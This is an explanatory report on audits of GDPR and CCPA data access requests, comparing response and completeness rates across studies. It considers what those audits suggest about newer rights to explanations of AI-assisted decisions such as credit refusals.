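# What audits of data access requests reveal about rights to AI explanations

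## The rights at issue and how researchers test them

Data protection law in the European Union, and in some places outside it, lets people ask an organisation what information it holds about them. When a computer system has made an important decision about a person, EU law also lets that person ask how the system reached it. Since the mid-2010s researchers have tested these rights by sending real requests and recording who answers and what the answers contain. Their findings are relevant to newer laws that give people a right to an explanation of decisions involving AI, such as Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, because those laws also depend on a person asking and an organisation having to answer.

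*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), shows how such a request can arise. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had found her finances too weak. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the specialist company that made the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. It argued that a trade secret freed it from disclosing anything further.

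### What the law gives

The customer's "right of access" comes from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. A person who invokes this right makes an access request. The controller, the law's name for the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, must answer it. The controller must confirm whether it processes data about her and, if it does, give her a copy. It must also tell her why it uses the data, who receives the data, how long it expects to keep it, and where it got it if not from her. The full wording is in dataprotection.ro's *Rights of the data subjects*. The reply is usually free and due within one month, according to ISW Legal's *Right of access by the data subject*.

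A single access request can lead to a court ruling. Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, sent one to Facebook and received an enormous PDF file that included data he had already erased. In *Shattering one-way mirrors*, Ausloos and Dewitte describe how that file led to Schrems's complaints to the Irish regulator and eventually to the CJEU ruling that invalidated the European Commission's "Safe Harbour" decision on data transfers to the United States.

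In addition to the data, Article 15(1)(h) requires the controller to disclose the existence of automated decision-making and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and expected consequences of such decision-making for the person. An explanation request is one that asks how an automated or AI-supported decision about the requester was made, whether separately or as part of a wider access request. The GDPR does not define "meaningful". Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, point out that the word can mean either understandable or important, and that the French and Dutch versions of the regulation use words for "useful".

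The provision is also limited because it refers to the decisions covered by Article 22. That article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

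Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. If an employee looked at the score before the refusal went out, a controller can argue that the article does not apply and that it does not have to explain the logic. Custers and Heijne observe that on a very strict reading the article would hardly ever apply, since a human is usually involved at some point. The EU's data protection authorities, the regulators that handle complaints about access requests, rejected that reading in joint guidelines. Under the guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated when the human intervention in it is not meaningful. Custers and Heijne go further and argue that people can invoke Article 15(1)(h) for partly automated decisions too. The wording gives them some support, because it requires controllers to provide the information "at least" in Article 22 cases, which suggests that there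 may be others.

Trade secrets are the other limit. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves. Under Recital 63, access should not harm the rights of others, including trade secrets and the copyright in software, but these considerations should not result in withholding all information. A controller may therefore withhold some information, but the recital does not specify how much.

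In 2017, before the GDPR applied, legal scholars disagreed over whether it contained a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, distinguished a general account of how a system works, which a controller can give before any decision, from the reasons for a particular decision, which normally exist only afterwards. They argued that Article 15 guarantees only the general account, and called this a "right to be informed". A credit applicant would learn what types of data the scoring system considers, but not how heavily her own data had counted. They pointed out that the words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in Recital 71, and that lawmakers seem to have deliberately left such a right out of the binding text after including it in an earlier draft. Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information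 and the right to explanation*, replied that meaningful information about the logic of a decision is an explanation, whatever it is called. They proposed to judge whether information is meaningful by what it lets a person do. For example, it should let someone without technical training contest the decision or tell whether she has a discrimination claim. The CJEU ruled in favour of a right to explanation in 2025, but most of the audits date from the years when a controller could still cite respectable authority for giving only a general answer.

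California has a comparable "right to know" under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which gives businesses 45 days to answer a resident's request and another 45 if they notify the person. Before releasing specific pieces of data, a business must verify the requester's identity by matching at least three details against its own records and obtaining a declaration signed under penalty of perjury (Van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025, *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*).

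### How an audit works

In a compliance audit, researchers or volunteers file real requests and score the replies against the law. Nearly every choice they make in this process affects the result. Two audits can report different response rates (the share of requests that get a substantive reply) partly because they use different counting methods.

The choice of organisations determines what an audit's results describe. For Ausloos and Dewitte, three students on an advanced master's programme in technology law at KU Leuven picked 66 online services, mainly ones they used themselves. Social media made up about a quarter of the list, with online shops and sharing-economy services at 22 percent each. The list is a fair picture of a young European's online accounts, but it has no category for banks, insurers or employers, where an automated refusal does the most damage. Van Kempen and colleagues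 instead took all 543 entries in California's official registry of data brokers, companies that collect and sell data on people with whom they have no direct relationship. They removed 89 entries, 50 of them duplicates, which left 454 brokers that could receive a request. Unlike removing duplicates, removing organisations that nobody can reach raises the response rate by leaving out some of the worst performers.

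The organisation also needs to have data to disclose. The Leuven students registered with each service and used it for a while, so that it would hold data on them. Nobody opens an account with a data broker, so the California requests were sent blind, without knowing whether the broker held any data on the requester. Most of the brokers had nothing on the researcher who wrote to them. Van Kempen and colleagues compare earlier audits and report response rates of 55 to 93 percent where the organisations already held data on the requester, against 57 percent for their own blind requests. The figures overlap, and the audits also differ in sector, country and year, so prior contact cannot explain all of the variation. Prior contact is more useful for checking the replies, because a researcher who created the data can recognise a false "we hold nothing about you". To request an explanation, a researcher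 needs to have been subject to an actual decision. Being turned down by an insurer's or employer's algorithm is much harder to arrange than opening a shopping account, which takes five minutes, and harder still to repeat across fifty firms.

A standard letter makes the replies comparable because every organisation gets the same question, but it also limits what the audit can find. If the template never mentions automated decisions, a reply that omits them is weak evidence that the organisation refuses to explain them. The channel used to send a request can also affect the results. Van Kempen and colleagues used whatever method each broker preferred, to give it the best chance of answering. They telephoned only when forms and email had both failed, because a call leaves no proof of submission. Their figures therefore describe brokers under favourable conditions. The Leuven students used only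 desktop websites, and Ausloos and Dewitte acknowledge that a phone app might have given better or worse results.

Auditors usually write as ordinary customers because a company might take more care over a letter from a university. But a law student knows which article to cite and does not give up after the first evasive answer. Ausloos and Dewitte describe their students as much more knowledgeable and motivated than the average person. It is therefore hard to blame such requesters for poor results, and people who have never heard of Article 15 might not match their good ones.

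The organisation then asks for proof of identity, with good reason, since some researchers have tested whether they could obtain other people's data by impersonating them. How far the auditor complies affects the score. The California researcher supplied every detail the brokers asked for, and redacted identity documents unless a broker insisted on a full copy. An auditor who stopped at the first request for a passport would record many more failures, some of which would arguably be the auditor's fault. Requests can also fail because the auditor has too little identification to offer. In one earlier study that van Kempen and colleagues describe, the requesters could give websites only an IP address, and every attempt failed.

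Auditors also need a rule for dates. Van Kempen and colleagues set up a dedicated email address and logged when each request went out, when the broker acknowledged it and when the answer came. They subtracted the time the researcher took to supply extra details, so that brokers were not blamed for that delay. Each auditor must decide whether a reply in week seven counts as a reply, a late reply or a failure, and how many reminders to send. The Leuven students actively followed up with their correspondents. An audit with reminders measures what a persistent person can get, which will often be more than a single email would get.

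The final step, coding the replies, requires the most judgement. The Leuven students filled in an online survey after each stage. Some items were counts, such as the number of clicks to find the instructions or the number of days until an answer. Others were ratings from one to five, which the students had to justify in words. The counts are easy to check, but deciding whether a reply is complete, meaning that it contains everything the law requires, takes legal knowledge. The legal standard can also change. The students filed their requests in 2017, so Ausloos and Dewitte scored the replies against the 1995 directive, which the GDPR later replaced.

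### The limits of posing as a customer

These tests make work for people who have not agreed to take part. The best-known failure is a 2021 study in which researchers at Princeton and Radboud universities examined how websites handle requests under the GDPR and the CCPA. Their software searched each site for the right contact address and, if it found a likely enough match, sent one or several emails. The emails imitated questions from real users about the site's procedures but made no access requests. Princeton's ethics board had determined that the project was not human subjects research. The study was about websites' practices, and the emails asked for no personally identifiable information.

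Many of those websites were run by one person or a handful of people. According to MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*, the emails mentioned neither Princeton nor a research project, and their wording left some recipients worried about regulators or lawsuits. A privacy lawyer quoted in Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021) objected that small operators with little money would have to pay outside lawyers to draft an answer. Jonathan Mayer, the principal investigator, apologised, permanently stopped the emails on 15 December 2021, advised recipients to disregard the ones already sent, and had deleted all the responses by the end of the month. The study produced no findings, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests*, thought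 it might even have made it harder for people to use their rights.

Ordinary audits are easier to justify, because a real person asks for something the law already obliges the organisation to provide. They still take up the recipient's time, and researchers still cannot announce the research in advance, because an organisation that knows it is being tested may behave differently. Sending sixty-six letters to established online services is easier to defend than sending an automated mailing that reaches hobby sites.

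A proposed amendment to the GDPR could make auditors' position less secure. It would let controllers refuse, delay or charge for access requests they consider abusive or excessive, according to EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), a position paper from a digital rights network that opposes the change. A controller could easily call a request abusive if the sender's real interest is research. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May 2026, shows that governments were still negotiating then.

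### A reply, a meaningful explanation and a faithful one

Audits of access requests mostly measure whether organisations reply. Rights to explanation entitle people to more than a reply, and the Austrian phone customer's case shows the difference. If the credit company had sent her a list with her date of birth, address and sex, she would have had a reply. A meaningful explanation would let her understand how those details led to the refusal and decide whether to contest it. The remark about equal weighting falls short of this because it is close to a generic explanation, an account of how a company makes decisions in general with nothing about the person who asked.

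A faithful explanation correctly states what produced the decision. An explanation can be clear, personal and useful for an appeal and still be wrong. The Vienna court that handled the customer's case suspected that the information she received did not reflect the actual profiling, because it showed very good credit standing while the profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

Auditors need different evidence at each level. To count replies, they need only the messages and their dates. To judge whether an explanation is meaningful, they have to compare it with a standard, and readers may disagree. Testing faithfulness requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the data and decision rule the organisation actually used. An auditor who opened an account and filled it with data has part of that knowledge and can notice a missing record. Normally, only the controller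 or the company that sold it the score knows the decision rule.

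## Four views of what the audits predict

Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan, the applicant asks why, and seven weeks later the bank replies with two vague paragraphs. The reply could mean that the right to ask is worth little, or that a regulator should have punished the bank. It could also be all that anyone can truthfully say about the bank's model, or a fair answer to a question that is expensive to answer in full. Each reading has serious defenders and leads to a different forecast for newer explanation rights such as Article 86 of the AI Act.

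### The right will stay on paper

Edwards and Veale made the most pessimistic forecast in 2017, before most of the audits. In *Slave to the Algorithm*, they argued that a right to explanation would help few of the people whom algorithms harm, because a claimant has to get past a series of obstacles, any one of which can end the claim.

Someone seeking an explanation must first know that a system made a decision about her. She must then show that it was a "decision" in the legal sense, which is difficult because a machine-learning model usually produces a classification or an estimate that a person or another system turns into a decision. Edwards and Veale illustrate the problem with a well-known case. In 2013 the Harvard researcher Latanya Sweeney found that searches for names associated with Black people brought up more Google adverts hinting at an arrest record. The pattern affects a racial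 group, but it is doubtful that seeing one such advert "significantly" affects one person, as Article 22 requires. Sweeney might have had a stronger claim if the advert had relied on data about her race. To show that, she would have needed to know the system's inputs, which would have required something close to the explanation she was seeking.

Edwards and Veale think Article 15 can be read broadly enough to cover partly automated decisions, as Custers and Heijne later argued. Their deeper objection is that an explanation often does little for the person who gets it, because most people lack the time, money and expertise to act on one. They compare this to online consent, where users click "I agree" without reading and the click then legitimises whatever the company does. They call the equivalent danger with explanations a "transparency fallacy". People may also want something other than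 an explanation. Mario Costeja González, who won the "right to be forgotten" case against Google in 2014, wanted a link to an old debt notice removed and apparently had no interest in why the search engine ranked it so high.

They do accept that an explanation may help someone overturn a credit refusal. A year later, in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they added that providing meaningful information about algorithms was more technically feasible than people commonly thought. They are pessimistic about individuals enforcing rights one by one, and would put more effort into building better systems and letting regulators and civil society groups examine whole systems.

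The historical record also supports this view. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions followed one in the 1995 directive, which drew on a French law of 1978. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, calls the 1995 rule a dead letter. Regulators had few resources, many could not impose serious sanctions, and many organisations did not take the law seriously. The law also leaves a gap for models. A finding that 80 percent of people in a certain postcode pay their bills late is not personal data until someone applies it to a person, so nobody has a right of access to the finding itself. Zuiderveen Borgesius had already questioned how much individual control can achieve in a 2014 thesis, *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, which distinguishes rules that empower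 people from rules that protect them regardless of the choices they make. The 2018 study stops short of predicting that the GDPR will fail, noting that compliance seemed to improve when it arrived and that it was too early to judge its effect.

The audits extend this argument, because an organisation that fails to hand over stored data will probably also fail at the harder task of explaining a decision. Handing over data mainly requires finding it, and the duty to do so is clear. To explain a decision, someone has to work out how the system treated the case, put that into plain words and decide which secrets to protect, and lawyers dispute the limits of the duty to do this. If few people ask for explanations, the organisation also has little reason to prepare.

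The inference from data requests to explanation requests assumes that organisations fail because the task is difficult. A company that ignores requests because nobody fines it would ignore both kinds, and might answer both once the fines began. The premise that few people ask is also dated. *Chronicling GDPR Transparency Rights in Practice* describes access as a "much-exercised right", used by curious individuals and organised campaigns. But that description covers access requests in general, and people could be asking for their data often and for explanations hardly ever.

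### Enforcement is the missing part

The privacy group noyb, which Max Schrems founded, blames similar failures on the companies and the authorities that tolerate them. According to noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026), only 16.5 percent of the access requests in its own cases received a satisfactory reply. Many of the requests went to large technology companies that already had automated tools for handling them, so lack of capacity is a poor excuse. Because the requests were tied to noyb's legal cases, the sample is better evidence of how companies treat a determined opponent than of how often an average company breaks the law.

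Ausloos and Dewitte reached a similar conclusion from their audit of online services. They accept that some hurdles, such as identity checks, can be legitimate, but found that many also helped companies avoid answering requests. Companies argued over what counts as personal data, or replied slowly and incompletely, so the person had to write again.

Ausloos and Dewitte nevertheless deny that the right of access is obsolete. People usually give consent once, before anyone can foresee what a company will do with their data. They can use the right of access for as long as the company holds the data, including after it changes what it uses the data for. Requests also expose violations that an understaffed regulator would not find by itself.

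On this view, campaigners, journalists, regulators and others can build on what individual requests uncover. Mahieu and Ausloos (2020) call this network an "ecology of transparency" in *Harnessing the collective potential of GDPR access rights*. They gave the European Commission about 30 examples of people using access rights for collective ends, including students who exposed discriminatory admission criteria and video makers who challenged the way YouTube withdraws advertising income. Mahieu traces the theory behind this view in *The Collective Use of Access Rights*. The American scholar Alan Westin saw access as a form of due process that lets a person understand and contest a decision, while the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà saw it as a way to reverse an imbalance of power, which he thought it could do fully only as part of a collective effort.

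Collective use also makes it easier to judge a reply. Participants in a study by Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten (2018) did not find their individual requests effective for learning how organisations used their data, but comparing replies to similar requests gave them a standard for judging each one. If one insurer lists the factors behind its prices, a competitor's claim that such a list would reveal trade secrets looks weak.

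The forecast is that explanation rights will work only where regulators and courts enforce them and where groups can pool requests. In 2020, Mahieu and Ausloos complained that enforcement was slow, too tolerant and inconsistent between countries, and that authorities gave such cases low priority. Courts and regulators have at least begun to work out what the GDPR requires. Metikos and Ausloos review their decisions in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* and argue that the questions in those cases also matter for interpreting the AI Act's right to explanation.

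Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps platform workers obtain their data, puts the strategy into practice. It grew out of a dispute in which Uber drivers used records of individual trips to convince the UK Supreme Court that they were "workers" with a right to the minimum wage, according to WageIndicator's *Gig Economy Data*. In November 2025 it demanded that Uber stop using AI to set drivers' pay, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's notice *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025). A collective action under Dutch law followed in September 2026. Uber has categorically rejected the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers in UK* (2026). The drivers want the pay system stopped, which fits Edwards and Veale's point that people often want a decision undone more than explained.

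A forecast that depends on enforcement is hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any failure on too little of it. The fairest test is to examine what people received after a regulator or court ordered an organisation to explain itself.

### A good explanation may not exist

Some researchers think that counting replies measures the wrong thing. They doubt that people who request an explanation would receive one that was both true and useful, even if every organisation answered on time and in good faith.

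Their doubts concern the methods that organisations use to explain complex models. The inner workings of a large neural network are hard to follow, so developers often apply a separate "post-hoc" method, which changes the inputs and observes how the output responds. Some of these methods assign weights to the inputs. A rejected borrower might learn, for example, that her age of 55 contributed 40 percent towards the refusal. Others give a counterfactual, such as that the bank would have approved her at 50 or younger. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, recommended counterfactuals partly because people can use them without understanding how the system works.

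The bank wants its refusal to stand, and the borrower wants to overturn it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that these methods are unsuitable when the two sides have opposing interests. Different methods, or different settings of the same method, can give different explanations of one decision. The bank can therefore pick the explanation that suits it without lying outright, and the borrower has no way to tell.

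*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that an honest bank would not solve the whole problem. The paper distinguishes two things a rejected borrower might want. If she accepts the decision, she may want "recourse", which means learning what she should change, for example by paying off another loan. "Contestability" is for a borrower who believes the decision is wrong and wants grounds to reverse it. Most technical work has concentrated on recourse.

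Contesting is harder because of how the lender decides. The lender intends to approve everyone whose chance of repaying, given their true circumstances, is above a cutoff. It does not know that chance, so it compares the cutoff with a model's estimate, calculated from the details it has on file. The decision can therefore be wrong because the model is inaccurate or because the details are incorrect.

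Now suppose an explanation shows that the borrower would have scored better if she had asked for a larger loan. That seems absurd, and it is good evidence that the model makes mistakes about applicants like her. It does not show that the model made a mistake about her. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanations, even combined with common sense, establish only that there is an error somewhere nearby. They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse its decision by its own standards:

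- Other models with equally good support disagree about this borrower.
- The lender has a fact about her wrong, and the correct one would change the result.
- The lender has left out a further fact that would overrule the result.

They also argue that EU law already gives people some rights to such evidence. If they are right, the copy of the data that audits usually request may help some borrowers more than an explanation would, because it can reveal a wrong income figure.

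Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, identifies a similar problem but proposes a different solution. Technical explanations often give consumers either too little to act on or a set of formulas and weights with no clear connection to their situation. The result is a "regulatory fiction", in which the lender complies on paper and the consumer learns nothing useful. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge may start from a hunch, but the written judgment has to give reasons that others can test against the law. Górski wants lenders to provide that kind of justification along with the technical account. The risk is that a lender could write legally sound and perhaps meaningful reasons that had nothing to do with what its model did.

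The forecast, then, is that response rates can rise while rejected applicants remain no better off. It applies best to complex models. Górski notes that financial institutions often prefer simple models that their staff can work with, and a lender can describe a simple scoring formula accurately if it wants to. The limits of explanation methods also don't excuse a company that never responds to access requests.

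### Most replies are reasonable

To answer a request, a company has to verify who is asking, search several systems and remove other people's data. The law lets companies protect trade secrets, and a pricing formula can be one of an insurer's more valuable ones. Companies may also fear that customers will use a detailed explanation to game the system, although Edwards and Veale think people overstate this danger. A short, general answer can seem to them a sensible compromise between these concerns and the customer's curiosity.

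The other argument for limiting access requests is that people misuse them. According to noyb, the European Commission gives this as a reason for the limits in its Digital Omnibus proposal, which noyb opposes and attributes to intense lobbying, especially by German industry. In noyb's example, an employee in a dispute over unpaid hours asks for the employer's record of the hours worked. The employer may object that a privacy right has become a free way to gather evidence for a lawsuit, but noyb considers this a proper use of the right. It adds that over 70 percent of data protection officers in its own survey did not consider such rights a significant workload, which weakens the argument that requests are a burden. Most of those officers presumably had ordinary access requests in mind, though, and explaining an individual decision may take longer.

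The most careful argument for leniency comes from research on insurance. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance* (2020), Dexe, Ledendal and Franke had customers ask seven Swedish home insurers how they set premiums. Two of the three researchers then joined others abroad to test insurers in four more countries, and the larger team considered several charitable readings of the vague replies it received.

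On one of these readings, insurers may not have legally owed their customers any account of the logic, because the price of home insurance may not be a solely automated decision with a significant effect. If so, insurers that named the factors they used told customers more than the law required. Some companies that cited business secrecy were at least as open as the rest. They may have understood the question well, answered most of it and withheld only one part. Most people can also guess why an address or the value of a house affects the premium, so a short list of factors may tell them more than a strict reader would assume.

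Despite these readings, the researchers found most replies lacking and doubted that an insurer could legally rely on what its customers already know. Their argument covers only organisations that answered. But it gives a reason to expect that newer laws will produce usable general explanations if they clearly state what organisations must provide, and that demands for much more detail will mainly add cost and disputes.

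### Where the views part

Five questions separate the four views. No defender has addressed all five, so some of the expected answers are extrapolations from their arguments.

| Question | The right will stay on paper | Enforcement is the missing part | A good explanation may not exist | Most replies are reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do organisations reply? | Often late, incompletely or not at all | Often not, because silence costs them little | Perhaps, but a high response rate would prove little | Mostly, apart from abusive or unclear requests |
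| Do they explain the decision? | Rarely, and many decisions fall outside the law | Seldom at the first request | They may send an explanation, but it rarely gives grounds to overturn the decision | Well enough for an ordinary customer, and sometimes beyond what the law requires |
| Why are the explanations thin? | The legal conditions are narrow, few people ask and the task is hard | Organisations avoid the duty and regulators let them | Available methods cannot show that a particular decision was wrong | Detail is costly, secrets need protection and the law is unclear |
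| Does pressure change this? | Only for a few people with time and help | Yes, especially through orders, lawsuits and pooled requests | It produces longer explanations that are no more useful | Clearer rules help, while further pressure mainly adds cost |
| Can anyone check that an explanation is true? | The person cannot, but an expert body might | Partly, by comparing replies and using regulators' powers to inspect | Not from the explanation alone | Regulators and courts can, without making secrets public |

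A low response rate does little to distinguish between the first two columns, because we would expect one under either. The effect of pressure is better evidence. If companies give meaningful explanations once a court orders them to, the right was enforceable all along. If they comply and the person still cannot tell whether the decision was wrong, the doubts about explanation methods become more credible. The reasons organisations give for refusing also matter. If a company refuses one customer but gives another a detailed answer about the same system, it cannot blame the technology for the refusal.

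The answer may also differ between organisations. A regulator needs to intervene when a data broker ignores every access request, but a bank that sincerely tries to explain a neural network may need to use a different model.

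## Do organisations reply to access requests?

Most organisations reply to access requests, but far fewer send everything the law requires. Published response rates are usually between 50 and 80 percent, but they are a poor guide to what requesters received. Three audits each had a response rate of 57 percent, yet in one of them nobody received any data.

### Three audits that arrived at 57 percent

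The oldest of the three predates the GDPR. *The unaccountable state of surveillance* (Norris, de Hert and colleagues, 2017) reports on a project in ten European countries whose researchers acted as ordinary citizens. *The honest data protection officer's guide* (L'Hoiry and Norris, 2015) explains how the team chose organisations from ten areas of life, including health, education, finance and policing. Researchers chose the school or shop nearest to their home or workplace. Where distance did not matter, as with a search engine, they chose the one they normally used or the national market leader. The sample therefore covers schools, banks and operators of security cameras, which audits of websites leave out.

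Of the team's 184 requests, 43 percent ended without disclosure, according to ITPro's *EU firms ignore more than 40% of customer data requests*. Results varied widely by type of organisation. Loyalty card schemes disclosed data in 86 percent of cases, while camera operators blocked or delayed seven in ten requests for footage.

Adhatarao, Lauradoux and Santos (2021), in *Why IP-based Subject Access Requests Are Denied?*, also report a 57 percent reply rate, with 62 replies to 109 requests. They visited websites without logging in and then asked for the data linked to their IP address, the number that identifies a device on the internet. In every reply, the website either refused the request or said it had found nothing. Twenty websites had apparently searched for the sender's email address instead of the IP address, and reported that no such account existed. Thirty said they held no data,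 although ten of these had privacy policies stating that they process IP addresses.

The researchers had expected their requests to fail, because a website cannot easily tell who was using an IP address at a given time. The fact that none succeeded is therefore weak evidence that websites are unwilling to comply. The lack of replies is stronger evidence, since a website can explain a refusal even when it cannot grant the request. Of the 47 public bodies the researchers asked, almost all of them data protection authorities, 21 never replied.

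The remaining 57 percent comes from van Kempen and colleagues' audit of California's data brokers, and represents 259 of the 454 brokers they contacted. Only 22 brokers, just under 5 percent of those contacted, provided any personal data. Five of the 22 probably returned only details from the request itself, such as the researcher's name and email address, and three listed types of data without giving the data. Most of the rest of the 259 said they held nothing.

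"We hold nothing about you" is a complete reply if it is true, but the researchers had no way to check it. They could tell that one broker did hold data because the multiple-choice quiz it used to verify a researcher's identity included the researcher's exact current address as an option. The broker then never answered the request.

### What counts as a reply

Even within a single audit, the reply rate depends on what counts as a reply. For *Lessons in VCR Repair*, Samarin, Kothari and colleagues (2023) sent CCPA requests to the makers of 109 Android apps. Twenty-one makers never replied or broke off contact, which puts the reply rate at 81 percent (88 makers). The rate falls to 73 percent (80 makers) without the eight cases in which the researchers could not prove their identity to the company's satisfaction. Only 63 percent (69 makers) sent any data.

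Samarin and colleagues use a response rate of 73 percent when they compare their audit with others, while van Kempen and colleagues later list the same audit at 81 percent. Both figures are correct, but the higher one includes companies that wrote back to say they could not verify the requester, which is also how van Kempen and colleagues count replies from brokers.

A similar choice explains why one audit has two different figures. *GDPR* (Bufalieri, La Morgia and colleagues, 2020) examined 341 controllers, mostly popular websites where the researchers had opened accounts. They could send requests to 326 and obtained data from 212 of those, or 65 percent. Van Kempen and colleagues list this audit at 71 percent, which is the result if the 13 controllers that refused are counted as having replied and the nine requests that failed for technical reasons are left out of the total.

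The figure of 58 percent from Urban, Tatang and colleagues, in *A Study on Subject Data Access in Online Advertising after the GDPR*, is more confusing because later papers report it differently. The researchers asked online advertising companies for the data linked to a cookie, a small file that lets a company recognise a browser, in June 2018, a month after the GDPR took effect, and again in September. Van Kempen and colleagues say that 58 percent of the companies replied, while Samarin and colleagues say that 58 percent delayed responding.

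The original paper contradicts itself. Its introduction and conclusion state that 58 percent of companies missed the legal deadline, but its results table shows that in both rounds 21 of 36 companies (58 percent) had either sent data or said they held none by the deadline. The table is more credible, so 58 percent is the share that answered in time. The abstract also gives 21 as the number of companies that disclosed information in time, and if 21 of 36 answered, 42 percent did not. The table's first-round column adds up to 37 companies, but the second-round column adds up correctly and gives the same result.

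The comparison by Samarin and colleagues also lists this audit with a response rate of 89 percent. That matches the 32 companies in the first round that sent any reply, including those still asking for documents when the deadline passed. The answers can also change while the response rate stays the same. Between the two rounds, the number of companies that gave access fell from 14 to 8, while the number that said they held no data rose from 7 to 13.

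Reply rates also depend on deadlines and reminders. Ausloos and Dewitte report that 74 percent of online services had replied after five months, during which the students sent reminders at least monthly. Since 36 percent of those replies took more than 30 days, the rate after one month would have been about 47 percent. Of the data brokers that replied, by contrast, half did so within six days and about nine in ten within the legal limit of 45 days, so waiting longer would have added few replies. Of the 195 brokers that never answered, 69 had acknowledged the request, often with an automatic message. Counting an acknowledgement as a reply would have raised the brokers' rate from 57 to 72 percent.

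### Which organisations are in the total

The brokers' rate also depends on van Kempen and colleagues' decision to leave out 89 of the 543 entries in California's registry. They were right to remove the 50 duplicates, because otherwise the same company would count twice.

Another 29 brokers were unreachable or had made a request impossible in a way that breaks the law:

- Eleven had email addresses that did not accept the request.
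- Eight had websites that were down throughout the study.
- Seven had no privacy policy or contact details for requests.
- Two offered only a telephone number, where nobody answered and the caller could not leave a message.
- One demanded a notarised document, which California's rules forbid unless the business pays for it.

The 57 percent response rate excludes 29 brokers whose email addresses didn't work. A person requesting her data gets no reply from these brokers, just as she gets none from those that ignore her. If the 29 count as failures, the total rises to 483 brokers, the response rate falls to 54 percent, and the share that answered on time drops from just over half to just under half.

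The last ten exclusions are harder to classify. Seven brokers asked for details the researcher did not have, such as a particular cookie. Two had websites without basic encryption, and one announced that it had stopped selling consumer data. Counting these as failures too would lower the rate to 53 percent. Dividing by all 543 entries would give 48 percent, but that would count duplicate registrations as failures.

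The correction is small for the brokers because the researchers could reach most of them. Selection may have mattered more in the audit of Android apps. Samarin and colleagues began with 160 popular apps but wrote only to the 109 whose privacy policies mentioned the CCPA, to avoid burdening companies that the law might not cover. This probably raised the response rate. In Bufalieri and colleagues' audit of websites, 74 percent of the sites whose privacy policies described users' rights sent data, compared with 32 percent of those whose policies did not.

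The table gives each audit's result by its own method of counting.

| Audit | Law and year | Organisations asked | Reported response | Complete or satisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norris and colleagues | 1995 directive, published 2017 | 184 requests to public and private bodies in ten countries | 57% disclosed data | 29% handled lawfully |
| Ausloos and Dewitte | 1995 directive, 2017 | About 60 online services | 74% replied within five months | 22% satisfactory |
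| Urban and colleagues | GDPR, 2018 | 36 companies in online advertising, asked twice | 58% sent data or said they held none | Not scored |
| Bufalieri and colleagues | GDPR, 2019 | 326 controllers, mostly popular websites | 65% sent data | Not scored |
| Adhatarao and colleagues | GDPR, published 2021 | 109 websites | 57% replied | None granted |
| Samarin and colleagues | CCPA, published 2023 | 109 makers of Android apps | 73% replied and accepted the requester's identity | 8% disclosed everything the researchers had detected |
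| van Kempen and colleagues | CCPA, 2024–2025 | 454 data brokers | 57% replied | Not scored |
| noyb | GDPR, 2018–2026 | 121 requests from its own cases | About 70% replied | 16.5% satisfactory |

The response column is not a sound basis for ranking sectors or laws. Online services had a higher response rate than data brokers, for example, but the students had accounts with those services and kept sending reminders.

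### Complete replies are much rarer

The last column is more consistent, with fewer than a third of requests having a satisfactory outcome wherever auditors judged the quality of the replies. None of the services that the Leuven students contacted sent a complete answer to the first message, and the students considered 67 percent of the eventual replies insufficient. Some services misread the request altogether, though a simple count of replies would still treat their answers as successes. One deleted the student's account, wrote that it had now fulfilled the request, and added that it did not spend "expensive resources" on frivolous requests.

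Judging whether a reply is complete is difficult because the requester does not know what is missing. Ausloos and Dewitte compared each reply with the details the students had entered when they registered, and used a browser tool to see which other companies were tracking visitors to the site. Samarin and colleagues had stronger evidence because they used each app for 15 to 20 minutes on a phone that recorded all the data the app sent out, then compared the recording with the company's reply. Of the 68 app makers that sent specific data, only nine disclosed everything the researchers had seen their apps collect. Seven of the eight that said they held no data had collected some.

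This test is strict, because an app failed it by leaving out a single item. The most common omission was the advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise a phone, and many people would not notice its absence. A more serious omission was location data, which 21 apps had collected but their makers did not disclose.

Replies can also follow a pattern of usually omitting the data that customers are less likely to know about. The online shops in the audit by Bufalieri and colleagues all returned the customer's past purchases, which she already knew about. Only one returned her searches, although the shops' privacy policies and advertising methods suggested that they kept such records. The missing data may influence the advertisements or offers she sees.

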